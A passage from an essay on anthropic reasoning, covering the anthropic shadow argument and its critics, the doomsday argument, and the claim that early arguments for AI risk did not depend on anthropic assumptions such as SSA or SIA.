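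The anthropic shadow seems to have escaped this caution because it looked like ordinary statistics. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom did the calculations correctly and compared the result with familiar kinds of sampling bias, so readers had no warning that the argument relied on a disputed philosophical assumption. The doomsday argument, by contrast, sounds suspicious to almost everyone who hears it, so people looked for the flaw.

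The main critics of the anthropic shadow, Crisford, Taylor and Thomas, came from the same community as its supporters. LessWrong readers could also have found the critics' main point in *Non-poisonous cake*. In its example, you eat a piece of cake, see that a coin has landed tails and draw a conclusion from that. You then learn that the cake would have been poisonous if the coin had landed heads, so you couldn't have lived to see heads. The post argues that your conclusion should stay exactly the same. The community deserves some credit for producing these refutations, but less if few people read them.

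People's behaviour suggests they didn't hold the more extreme conclusions very firmly. Anyone who fully accepted Grace's odds of 100 million to one should have largely stopped worrying about an AI that kills us and spreads through space, but there is little sign that many people did. Cotra and Wiblin, who took the simulation argument seriously, didn't change their priorities much either.

The early case for worrying about AI also did not need anthropic reasoning. Bostrom in 2002, Yudkowsky in 2008 and Karnofsky in 2016 all relied on claims about what powerful machines might do or how soon people might build them. Those claims could be wrong, but they do not depend on SSA or SIA being correct.
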